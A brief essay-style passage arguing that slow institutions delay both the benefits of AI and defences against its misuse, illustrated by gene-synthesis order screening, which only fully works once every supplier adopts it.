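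Slow institutions may delay the benefits of AI by years, and they can delay defences against its misuse for just as long. For example, screening orders for genetic material works fully only once every supplier does it, because an attacker can go to any supplier that doesn't.
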